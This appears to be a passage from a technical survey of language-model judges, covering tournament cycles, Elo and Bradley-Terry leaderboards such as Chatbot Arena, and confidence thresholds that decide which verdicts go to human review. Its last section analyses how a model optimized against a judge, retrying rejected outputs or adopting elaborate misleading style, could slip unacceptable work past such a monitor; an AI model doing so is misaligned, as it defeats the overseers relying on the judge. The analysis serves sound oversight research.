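Many cycles don't harm a confidence score. An overseer doesn't need to know the order of the answers in a cycle if they are all correct or all incorrect. But a cycle of three that contains both kinds always includes exactly one verdict in which an incorrect answer beats a correct one. Labelled anchor items can show how common these mixed cycles are.

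Even cycles that contain both correct and incorrect answers don't necessarily ruin calibration. If they give correct and incorrect answers similar ratings, a curve fitted to the anchors will assign those ratings a middling probability, which may be accurate on average but does little to distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. The probability can be relied on only if the anchors are compared with the same mix of opponents as the other answers, because a cycle makes an answer's rating depend on its opponents.

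A single score is not enough when mixed cycles keep appearing in both orders and affect answers near the cutoff for review. If the criteria conflict, the overseer can run a separate tournament for each criterion and use the labels to measure how well each one predicts correctness. In the example with errors and clarity, a tournament judged only on errors would restore the order A, B, C. If the judge switches between incompatible claims, as DeepSeek-R1 did about Denver, a person should check the answer.

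Repairing the order without labels is less promising. Gupta and Kumar tried removing all cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this didn't consistently improve agreement with people. They also found that a judge with few cycles can still rank systems very differently from people. Only 4.1% of Mistral Small's triples were cycles, but its ranking of the eight summarization systems had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ranking.

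### Do direct scores avoid the problem?

A single set of direct scores can't contain a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Direct scoring therefore avoids one real defect of tournaments, which is that ratings depend on the choice of opponents. But random scores would contain no cycles either, so the absence of cycles isn't evidence that a judge is accurate.

The judge can still be inconsistent when it scores answers one at a time. It may penalize errors heavily in one answer and reward clarity in the next, and the change in criteria won't be visible in the scores. Xu and colleagues do not establish to what extent converting scores into preferences would create cycles. Cycles could arise if the judge rescored both answers for every pair, because scores can vary between calls.

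In Gupta and Kumar's study, the judges' direct scores were least informative on fluency and factual consistency, where cycles were also common. For each summary, Gupta and Kumar calculated a range around the judge's score that would contain the human score at least 90% of the time. On average, the range covered 4.5 to 5 of the five possible scores for these two criteria and about three for relevance. On fluency, one judge had cycles on two thirds of the articles. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so there was little real difference for direct scoring or pairwise comparison to detect.

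*TrustJudge* (2025) identifies another inconsistency: a judge gives one answer the higher score but prefers the other when it compares them. The paper attributes this to the information lost by scoring on a coarse scale. A few dozen labelled pairs would show whether scoring or comparison is right more often when the two disagree.

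## Elo-style rankings of models and what they track

Public leaderboards use tournaments to rank whole models instead of single answers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which opened in May 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Nobody checks whether either answer is correct, so the ratings measure what visitors prefer.

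### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena began with online Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the votes. In December 2023, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, replaced them with Bradley-Terry ratings, which don't. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players, whose strength changes, but not most language models, which stay the same between votes. Zhu's blog posts on the Arena describe a demonstration in which recalculating the Elo ratings with the votes in reverse order changed them substantially.

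The order of matches can change the final Elo ratings. For example, two models start with equal ratings and play ten matches with K = 32, winning five each. Model A finishes 50 points behind model B if it wins the first five matches, and 50 points ahead if it wins the last five.

LMSYS first tried to repair online Elo by averaging the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. The averages were stable, but the spread between orderings made the confidence intervals too wide. With Bradley-Terry ratings, the intervals come from the bootstrap. A program draws votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then fits the ratings again. *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller arena that follows the same method, repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. (The site's academic paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024),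 also tests a formula called the sandwich estimator. Its intervals were wider than the bootstrap's in small samples but more stable, and narrower in large ones.)

Online Elo has an advantage when a model changes over time. Companies can update a hosted model without notice, and a Bradley-Terry fit then averages the old version with the new one. LMSYS therefore lists dated versions of a model separately where it can.

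### What a gap in points means

On the Arena's scale, a 10-point lead corresponds to a 51% win rate, 50 points to 57%, 100 points to 64% and 200 points to 76%. One unit of the Bradley-Terry ratings used in earlier sections is about 174 points.

A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a model with a 64% win rate may be preferred in fewer than 64% of votes. About 40% of the human votes in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* are ties. At that rate, a model with a 100-point lead, which corresponds to a 64% win rate, could win 44% of votes, tie 40% and lose 16%. Dropping the ties would give it 73% of the remaining votes and a 176-point lead. The convention for counting ties doesn't change the order of these two models, but it greatly affects the size of the gap between them.

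Counting ties this way also discards information about quality. Voters in *RSI Arena* can choose "both are bad", one of the few kinds of vote in an arena that indicate how good the answers are in absolute terms. This counts as half a win for each model, just like a tie between two excellent answers.

### Rankings the votes can't settle

A rank interval covers all the places a model could plausibly hold. *SWE-Duel* (2026) computed 95% rank intervals for 11 coding agents from a tournament. The leader, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, could be anywhere from first to fifth. Five other agents also had intervals that included first place. No two neighbours in the ranking were distinguishable, but some larger differences were clear. Claude Opus 4.8 had an interval of 1 to 6 with one agent program and 7 to 9 with another, so each rating applies to a model together with its software.

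Combining a few human votes with many verdicts from a judge can narrow rank sets. The simplest version takes a model's win rate according to the judge over all the comparisons and corrects it by the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a random sample. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People also vote on a random 200 of these. In that sample, the judge prefers A in 61% of comparisons and people prefer it in 53%, a difference of 8 points. The corrected win rate is 60 − 8, or 52%.

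How much this helps depends on how often people and the judge agree. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, people and the judge chose the same winner in 72% to 78% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie. With 75% agreement and closely matched models, the corrected win rate is about as uncertain as one based on the 200 human votes alone. Giving the judge's verdicts less weight reduces that uncertainty, but even with the best weight, all 10,000 verdicts reduce it only as much as about 67 extra human votes would.

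Some uncertainty remains no matter how many votes there are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) points out that the Bradley-Terry model needs a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other. If two groups of models are never compared with each other, adding 100 points to every score in one group changes no prediction about the observed votes, so the votes can't show which group is better.

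Ratings are also harder to compare when few matches connect the models. In 2023, the March version of GPT-4 was rated about 50 points higher than the June version, but LMSYS had retired the March version before many newer models arrived. LMSYS suggested that voters may have changed, that the March version may have benefited from never meeting the newer models, or that people may really have preferred it. The existing votes couldn't settle the question, so LMSYS brought the March version back. It was still doing well after 1,000 new votes.

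### Replacing the voters with a judge

Collecting thousands of human votes for each new model takes much longer than having a language model judge compare the same answers. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas tested how closely ratings from these judges match those based on people's votes. Eight open-weight judges each evaluated about 25,000 pairs of answers from Arena data covering 55 models. The judges scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and saw each pair in both orders. The average difference in scores decided the winner, and a pair counted as a tie if swapping the answers reversed the result.

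The judges ranked the models well but exaggerated the gaps between them, rating strong models too high and weak models too low. The rank correlation with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.98, but the judges' ratings were off by 46 points on average.

A language model judge can widen the Elo gaps between models without changing their ranking. Suppose people prefer one model to another in 64% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points. If a judge prefers it in 75% of the same comparisons, the gap becomes 191 points. This could happen because the judge applies a small preference more consistently than a varied crowd of voters does. A larger gap therefore doesn't show that the judge is better at recognizing quality.

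Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching mainly to lost information, because a narrow win counts as much as a decisive one. When the judge's scores were close, it agreed with people only 53% of the time, leaving out ties. When they differed by more than 4 points, it agreed 85% of the time. Their method, Soft-Elo, therefore replaces each verdict with a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × s))

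The method uses s, model A's lead over model B in the judge's scores, and β, a number fitted to human votes, to estimate the probability that A wins. With β at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives A a 52% chance of winning, and a lead of 4 gives it 88%. The Bradley-Terry fit then uses these probabilities in place of wins and losses. To test the method on a model, the researchers fitted β only to votes between other models, so a new model needs no human votes of its own.

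Soft-Elo reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order of the models. With an error of 17.9 points, the predicted win rate in an even match would be about 53% instead of 50%.

The remaining error matters when two models are close, so Kargi and Salinas use conformal prediction to put an interval around each rating. This method measures how wrong the judge's ratings were for models that people have already rated.

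1. For each of 27 models, take the difference between the judge-based rating and the human one, ignoring its sign.
2. Divide it by the standard error of the judge-based rating, which comes from resampling the model's comparisons.
3. Sort the 27 results and take the second largest as the multiplier.
4. For a new model, add and subtract the multiplier times its own standard error.

If the new model resembles the 27 models, its human rating falls within the interval at least 90% of the time. The table shows the average error and the typical width of the interval, both in points. "Verdicts" means ratings from wins, losses and ties.

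| Judge | Error, verdicts | Error, Soft-Elo | Width, verdicts | Width, Soft-Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 261 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 55.9 | 15.7 | 220 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.2 | 21.0 | 235 | 143 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 14.4 | 244 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | 212 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | 249 | 133 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.5 | 19.8 | 187 | 103 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 132 | 78 |

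On the 28 models held out for testing, the Soft-Elo intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time. Even the narrowest intervals extend about 37 points in each direction, which is too wide to separate most neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard.

The intervals can fail when the models or prompts change. When Kargi and Salinas applied the multiplier from the original data to a collection with newer models, the intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time instead of 90%. On a collection of French conversations, the figure was 82%. Recomputing the multiplier with human ratings from the new collection raised coverage to about 94% in both cases. Reusing the original β worked much better, increasing the average error by less than a point.

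These figures leave out two Qwen judges that did badly on the French data. Their score differences were weak predictors of which answer people preferred, and Soft-Elo lowered their rank correlations from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 0.81 to 0.58. One of them, Qwen3-32B, reversed 47% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. An overseer could have found this warning sign without any human votes.

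Because the labels are people's preferences, the intervals will not reveal a wrong answer that voters and judges both like.

### How few votes can change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first on a leaderboard. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the change.

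| Tournament | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes were losses by the second-placed version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these strongly influence the ratings. If a model is expected to win 95% of its comparisons with an opponent, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

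This result is less serious than it sounds. The Chatbot Arena votes come from an old public dataset, and removing the two most damaging votes is very different from losing two at random. The test mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which a confidence interval would also suggest. But Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where the intervals put one model alone in first place, and that model lost sole first place after they removed a small share of the votes.

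MT-Bench's rankings may have been sturdier because it has carefully written questions and expert voters. It also compares only six models, which leaves more room for large gaps between them. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those based on language model verdicts.

Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger than a few odd votes. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the Arena's ranking. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

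### Publishing the best of many attempts

A company can also raise its rating by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena.

The highest of several noisy ratings is too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

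LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two ratings of the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals. The 17-point difference was indeed ordinary noise, at only about 1.1 standard errors, but a company exploits such noise when it publishes the higher of two ratings. The two versions of the larger model differed by about 2.2 standard errors, so that difference was probably partly real.

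The two sides also disagreed about how much a company can gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives conflicting figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions differ, and put the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

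A simple calculation that assumes all the versions are equally good reproduces LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes, 40% of them ties, a rating has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of 50 such ratings is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 11 points. The gain is larger with fewer votes. Ratings as uncertain as those of the identical Cohere models have a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

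Fresh votes remove this kind of error, as LMArena argued, but they don't remove a real difference in how much voters like each version. LMArena considers it good that testing helps companies find their best models. Meta's Llama 4 entry shows the risk. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison criticized LMArena's first reply for ignoring the incentive that private testing gives companies to game the ranking.

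Arena's current rules do more to correct for lucky scores than to reduce the incentive to test many versions. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions in private, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Arena lists only publicly available models, and it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the ratings, and it keeps a public list of retired models. Singh, Nan and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and limit the number of versions a company can test.

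In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two biases in votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. Voters tended to prefer the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when they were made by the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. The fit estimates a constant for each bias, much like the position constant used for judges.

### A precise rating can measure the wrong thing

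A rating is precise if it would change little with a new set of votes, and valid if it measures what we want to know. Confidence intervals describe only precision. Kargi and Salinas give an example from Arena-Hard, which ranks models by how often a judge prefers them to a baseline. Gemini 2.5 came second with a win rate of 79% (±2 points) under one judge, and eighth with 49% (±2.5 points) under another. Both intervals are narrow, but they don't overlap, so at most one can contain the true value of what we want to measure.

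Models can also become better at winning comparisons without becoming much better at anything else. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the real Arena. But this makes the experiment more relevant to language model judges, because it suggests that a model can learn what a judge rewards.

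Some arenas try to separate substance from style by estimating how features of style affect the votes. In *RSI Arena*, a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate between answers that don't differ in style. Such estimates correct only for the features that researchers measure, and the right correction can vary by task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so it made uncorrected ratings the default for search again.

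### Do higher-rated answers contain more truth?

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, one of the few systems whose Elo ratings researchers have compared with correct answers. The system generates scientific hypotheses, compares them in a tournament, and uses the ratings to decide which ones to develop further. If the ratings tracked something other than quality, the system would develop the wrong hypotheses.

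The researchers tested the ratings on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. They grouped the system's answers by Elo rating and measured the accuracy of each group. Higher-rated answers were more likely to be correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was right 78.4% of the time. With 198 questions, that figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

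This is good evidence that the ratings contained information about correctness on these questions. Grouping answers by rating and checking each group's accuracy also produces a rough calibration curve, with the GPQA answers as anchor items. But more than a fifth of the top-rated answers were wrong, and the 78.4% accuracy doesn't show how much the tournament contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the 78.4% with the accuracy of choosing the most common answer and of choosing by the model's stated confidence in the same answers.

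The curve can't be used for research hypotheses, because they are rated against different opponents. The judge may also be worse at recognizing a good hypothesis than at finding the right answer to an exam question. Google Research notes that the Elo rating "is not based on an independent ground truth".

Researchers could find out what the ratings mean for hypotheses by using anchor items that experiments have already confirmed or refuted, provided the results aren't in the model's training data. Even then, hypotheses that someone chose to test may differ from untested ones.

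## Using a judge's confidence to decide what people must review

An overseer who can't check everything needs the judge's confidence only to decide whether to accept its verdict on a case or send the case to a person. A calibrated probability is enough for this if the overseer knows how bad a wrong acceptance is compared with a review. For example, if a wrong acceptance is 20 times as bad as a review, accepting is worthwhile when the chance of error is below 1 in 20, which means the judge's confidence is above 95%.

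Overseers rarely know these costs. They can instead set a limit on the error rate among accepted verdicts and use labelled cases to find the confidence threshold that meets it. This method uses only the order of the confidence scores. If every score is 20 points too high, the threshold also rises by 20 points and the same cases pass. Tournament ratings can therefore serve as confidence scores without being converted to probabilities. Better discrimination lets more cases pass at the same error rate.

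### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Suppose people have checked a random sample of 200 verdicts and found 40 wrong. The overseer wants at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Wrong minus 10% of accepted | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 2% | −5 | 6% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 5 | 5% | −5 | 9% |
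| 0.80 | 130 | 12 | 9% | −1 | 13% |
| 0.70 | 160 | 22 | 14% | +6 | 18% |
| Any | 200 | 40 | 20% | +20 | 24% |

It is safer to choose a threshold whose observed error is below 10% by some margin. The lowest threshold with an observed error below 10% is 0.80, but if the overseer picks it because of its low error in this sample, its error on future cases will tend to be higher.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) uses the upper bound in the last column, which is the highest true error rate at which a sample would still contain this few errors 10% of the time. The overseer starts with the strictest threshold, lowers it step by step, and keeps the last one before the bound exceeds the limit. In the example, that threshold is 0.90, so people review half of the cases. If we repeated the procedure with many labelled samples, the true error rate would stay within the limit for at least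 90% of them.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the fifth column instead. Its rule picks the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong verdicts is at least 1 below 10% of the number accepted. This gives a threshold of 0.80, so people review 35% of the cases. The rule accepts more verdicts because it is designed only to keep the error rate within the limit on average over labelled samples. An individual sample can therefore lead to a threshold that is too low.

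The theorem behind this second rule is wrong as stated. Suppose a judge is wrong 15% of the time however confident it is. Every threshold gives an error rate of 15%, so a method that guarantees an error rate of at most 10% must never accept anything. But in 20% of labelled samples, the ten most confident verdicts are all correct, and the rule then finds a threshold and accepts verdicts. The proof treats the labelled cases and the new case as interchangeable, even though only the labelled ones influenced the threshold. The upper-bound method can also accept verdicts from this judge, but in at most 10% of labelled samples, as its guarantee allows. The mistake should matter little when confidence is informative and the sample is large.

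Strict limits require many labels under either rule. Even if the judge makes no errors on the accepted cases, a 10% limit requires 22 accepted cases with the upper bound and 10 with the *SCOPE* rule. A 1% limit requires 230 with the upper bound and 100 with the *SCOPE* rule.

### Future cases must resemble the labelled ones

Both methods assume that labelled and future cases are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. A random sample of the cases an overseer is about to process meets this condition, but last month's cases may not if the questions or the model have changed since. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because the methods set a stricter threshold for a poor judge.

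A system can also meet an overall error limit and still fail on one kind of case. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tests a system that passes uncertain cases from JEV, an inexpensive judge that returns only probabilities, to a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. One threshold came from 96 labelled pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from the harder JudgeBench. The rule for choosing it allowed the system to be up to two percentage points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol. On new pairs, the system was 0.8 points more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol on RewardBench but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. An overseer who handles both easy and hard tasks should label a separate sample and set a separate threshold for each.

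### How many cases pass

Badshah and colleagues had four open-weight judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, then averaged each judge's two probabilities that answer A was better. Averaging lowers confidence when the verdict depends on the order. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, it raised the mean AUROC from 0.72 with a single order to 0.75.

The researchers randomly split each dataset in half 1,000 times, each time setting thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted with a 10% error limit.

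| Pairs from | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 59% | 89% | 98% | 94% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| MT-Bench | 25% | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| JudgeBench | 2% | 11% | – | – |

On the first three datasets, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9%, just within the limit. Halving the limit to 5% reduced the share of verdicts accepted on MT-Bench to 2% for the smallest judge and 7% for the largest. The tests left out pairs that people had called a tie. An overseer can't remove such pairs in advance, so acceptance rates would probably be lower in practice.

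More accurate judges need much less review. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 Astra was right on 93% of 350 JudgeBench pairs, so under a 10% limit on errors, people would not need to review any of its verdicts on similar pairs. A limit below 7% would still require a confidence threshold.

The earlier method, Cascaded Selective Evaluation, tries inexpensive judges before expensive ones. In the main tests by Jung and colleagues, Mistral 7B judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and if that model's confidence was also too low, to GPT-4 Turbo. The system declined to judge if none was confident enough. The researchers measured confidence by prompting each judge five times, each time with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the resulting probabilities.

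With 500 labelled pairs of summaries and a target of 90% agreement with people, the cascade accepted 56% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 Turbo alone, with its threshold set from the observed error, accepted 58% of cases but met the target in only 48% of splits. The margin for error therefore only slightly reduced the share of cases accepted. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a similar benefit with about 100 labels. The risk of losing more than two points of accuracy fell from about 45% to about 5% when the threshold was chosen from a confidence bound.

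Cases that judges decline tend to be harder for people too. When Jung and colleagues collected extra human votes on chat responses, an average of 90% of people agreed with the majority on accepted cases, but only 82% did on declined ones. An overseer may therefore need several reviewers for each declined case, which the error limit does not cover.

### Better confidence scores and larger panels

A confidence threshold is less useful when higher scores don't always mean more agreement with people. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found this problem in the scores that Jung and colleagues used. They therefore trained a small neural network to predict which verdicts people would agree with, based on the judge's probabilities under prompts with different examples. They used about 3,000 training examples per dataset.

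The trained scores usually improved on the original ones. In a cascade ending with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of test runs that reached 85% agreement rose from 90% to 93% on Chatbot Arena and from 74% to 79% on summaries. On HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless responses, it reached only 52%, up from 47%, although the method is supposed to succeed in at least 90% of runs.

Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. But the upper-bound test's guarantee doesn't depend on a steady rise, because the test stops at the first threshold that fails. Poor ordering should make it accept fewer cases without letting through more errors. Some runs may have failed because the test samples were small, but with the judges' raw probabilities as confidence, no run on HH-RLHF reached the target. Some other assumption, which the paper doesn't identify,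 must have failed in those tests.

Uncertain cases can also go to a different kind of evaluation instead of another judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this with an upper bound on error that covers both stages. The two-stage method accepted more verdicts than a single stage did, and its observed error stayed within the limit in every configuration tested.

Another option is to combine many judges, including weak ones. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the overseer can reverse its verdicts. If the overseer knew exactly how reliable every judge was, adding another judge could never make the combined probabilities worse on average. In practice, the overseer has to estimate reliability from labels.

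In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared full panels of 38 to 174 judges with panels of the three, five or ten most accurate ones. Li recalibrated both kinds of panel in the same way and scored them by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct verdict (lower is better). On RewardBench 2, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate judges. The full panel did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons across four datasets.

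These losses are too low to accept without checking. A verdict on the wrong side of 50% has a log loss of at least 0.69, so the full panel's average of 0.016 on JudgeBench means that at most 2.3% of its recalibrated verdicts were wrong. Before recalibration, 26% were wrong, and recalibrating a single probability shouldn't normally correct so many. The correct response may have been coded the same way in most pairs, which would let recalibration predict the label with almost no information from the judges. Until someone rules this out, the theoretical argument is a better reason to keep weak judges than Li's figures are.

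### From a better answer to an acceptable one

The guarantees in *SCOPE* and *Trust or Escalate* apply to verdicts comparing two answers, so both answers may be unacceptable even when an accepted verdict is right. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees from two candidates to several, but they still don't establish that any candidate is good enough. *SCOPE* and *Trust or Escalate* both leave the assessment of single outputs to future work.

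The threshold methods need little change. People label single outputs as acceptable or unacceptable, each output gets a score, and an error is an unacceptable output that passes. The score can be a directly stated probability or a tournament rating. We lack evidence about how many outputs would pass.

Direct scores for single outputs can be useless when the judge has no reference text to check the outputs against. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, three judges decided whether 200 chatbot responses contained invented information. Without a reference text, they agreed with the human labels on only 54% to 56% of responses, although their average confidence was 91% to 96%. JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so no threshold could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A tournament would help only if comparing responses made it easier for the judge to recognize invented information, and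 the study didn't test this.

A tournament also needs opponents, which a single new output doesn't have, so an overseer has to store labelled anchor items with fixed ratings and compare each new output with them.

1. Choose correct and incorrect anchors from similar tasks, run a tournament among them, and store their ratings.
2. Compare the new output with several anchors, putting it first in half of the comparisons.
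3. Keep the anchors' ratings fixed and fit only the new output's rating.
4. Accept the output if its rating is above a threshold set on other labelled outputs that went through the same comparisons.

The last step needs labelled outputs beyond the anchors. To save labels, an overseer can rate each anchor as if it were new, using only the other anchors as opponents, but then the formal guarantee no longer applies exactly.

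Ten comparisons with anchors of similar quality leave a standard error of about 0.63 rating points. On a calibration curve with a slope of 1.2, an output with a true probability of 50% could easily be assigned anything from 32% to 68%. All ten comparisons can run at once, but they use about 20 times as many input tokens as one direct question. If the judge model changes, the overseer has to rate the anchors again and set a new threshold. Direct elicitation also needs a new threshold, but it has no anchors.

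### When labels are scarce or wrong

Scarce labels are a bigger problem for a tournament with stored anchors than for direct elicitation, because the tournament needs labels for both the anchors and the threshold. The difference is smaller for a fixed pool of answers, where the overseer can label a random sample and use it to set a threshold on ratings from one shared tournament. A search found no experiment that compares how many outputs each method can accept with the same small number of labels.

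Wrong labels can make a threshold too strict or too lenient. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 5% of the time, so an overseer who allows at most 5% errors will send too many cases to people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* rechecked 26 answers about supplied texts where both JEV and GPT-6 had disagreed with the official label, and found that the text did not support the label in 24 of them.

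A confidence threshold is dangerous when people miss the same errors as the judge. Suppose that 10% of accepted outputs are wrong, but labelers notice only half of these errors. The observed error rate is then 5%, so a threshold that seems to meet a 5% limit actually lets through twice as many errors. Direct scores and tournament ratings both have this problem because they rely on the same labels. Neither method can correct it without better labels, such as those from running code or from experts with more time.

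### When failures are rare

A limit on the error rate among accepted outputs is not very informative when nearly all outputs are good. If 1% of outputs are unacceptable, accepting everything satisfies a 5% limit. The overseer needs to know what share of the unacceptable outputs the judge catches.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are unacceptable, and the judge flags 90 of them for review along with 5% of the acceptable ones. People then review 585 outputs and find the 90 unacceptable ones. Only about 0.1% of the unreviewed outputs are unacceptable, but they make up a tenth of all unacceptable outputs.

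Measuring the share of failures a judge catches takes many labels. To show with 90% assurance that the judge catches at least 90% of failures, an overseer needs 22 labelled failures, and the judge must catch all of them. At a failure rate of 1%, finding 22 failures means labelling about 2,200 randomly sampled outputs. Planting failures requires less labelling, but planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured share may be too high.

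Tournaments with random pairing are inefficient when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, only about 2% of comparisons pair an acceptable output with an unacceptable one, and the rest mostly rank acceptable outputs against each other. Comparing each output with stored examples of failures would avoid this waste. Direct elicitation takes one call per output at any failure rate, but a judge that gives nearly every output the same high score will miss failures too. *SCOPE* and *Trust or Escalate* don't test rare failures, so there is no direct evidence on which method would catch more of them.

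### When judges share an error

Sending a case to another judge doesn't help if both judges make the same mistake. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV was wrong on 75 of 350 JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of those. Even a system that always picked the more accurate judge for each pair would get 4% of the pairs wrong.

A panel can become very confident in a shared error. If ten independent judges, each right 70% of the time, all agree on a verdict, the odds that they are right are (7/3)^10, or nearly 4,800 to 1, but if the ten are effectively copies of one another, the odds are still 7 to 3. A labelled sample reveals this overconfidence because shared errors count in it like any others, and the threshold rises accordingly. This works only if shared errors don't become more common than they were in the sample.

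In theory, a tournament has a slight advantage because it can average out errors that depend on the opponent, but neither method corrects a shared tendency to overrate an answer. No experiment yet shows which method produces more confident shared errors.

### When a model learns to satisfy the judge

Exchangeability fails most clearly when the overseen model is optimized against the judge, because the threshold is set on outputs from before the model adapted and applied to outputs from afterwards. Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any formal training. If a judge passes 5% of unacceptable outputs and its errors are independent across attempts, a model that can retry after each rejection has a 64% chance of getting at least one unacceptable output through in 20 attempts.

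Jung and colleagues tested a milder change, using different chatbots to set the threshold and to test it. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade accepted 55% of cases instead of 63%, and it still met the target in 91% of splits. But those chatbots had not learned to exploit the judges, so the result doesn't show what would happen with chatbots optimized to do so.

Misleading style is closer to what a model might learn. *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.84 on pairs whose correct and incorrect answers had the same style, and 0.76 on pairs whose incorrect answer was more elaborate. When its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV's error rate was 5% on the same-style pairs and 17% on the others. A threshold set on ordinary pairs would therefore let through many more errors from a model that had learned to elaborate.

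Tournaments are probably at greater risk, because Tripathi and colleagues found that style swayed judges more when they compared answers than when they scored them separately. A model could also learn to beat a fixed set of anchors. But separate scoring isn't always safe either. In the same test of elaborate wrong answers, Skywork, a reward model that scores each answer on its own, chose the correct answer in 71% of pairs, compared with 77% for JEV and 90% for GPT-6. How strong the judge is may matter more than whether it compares answers or scores them separately.

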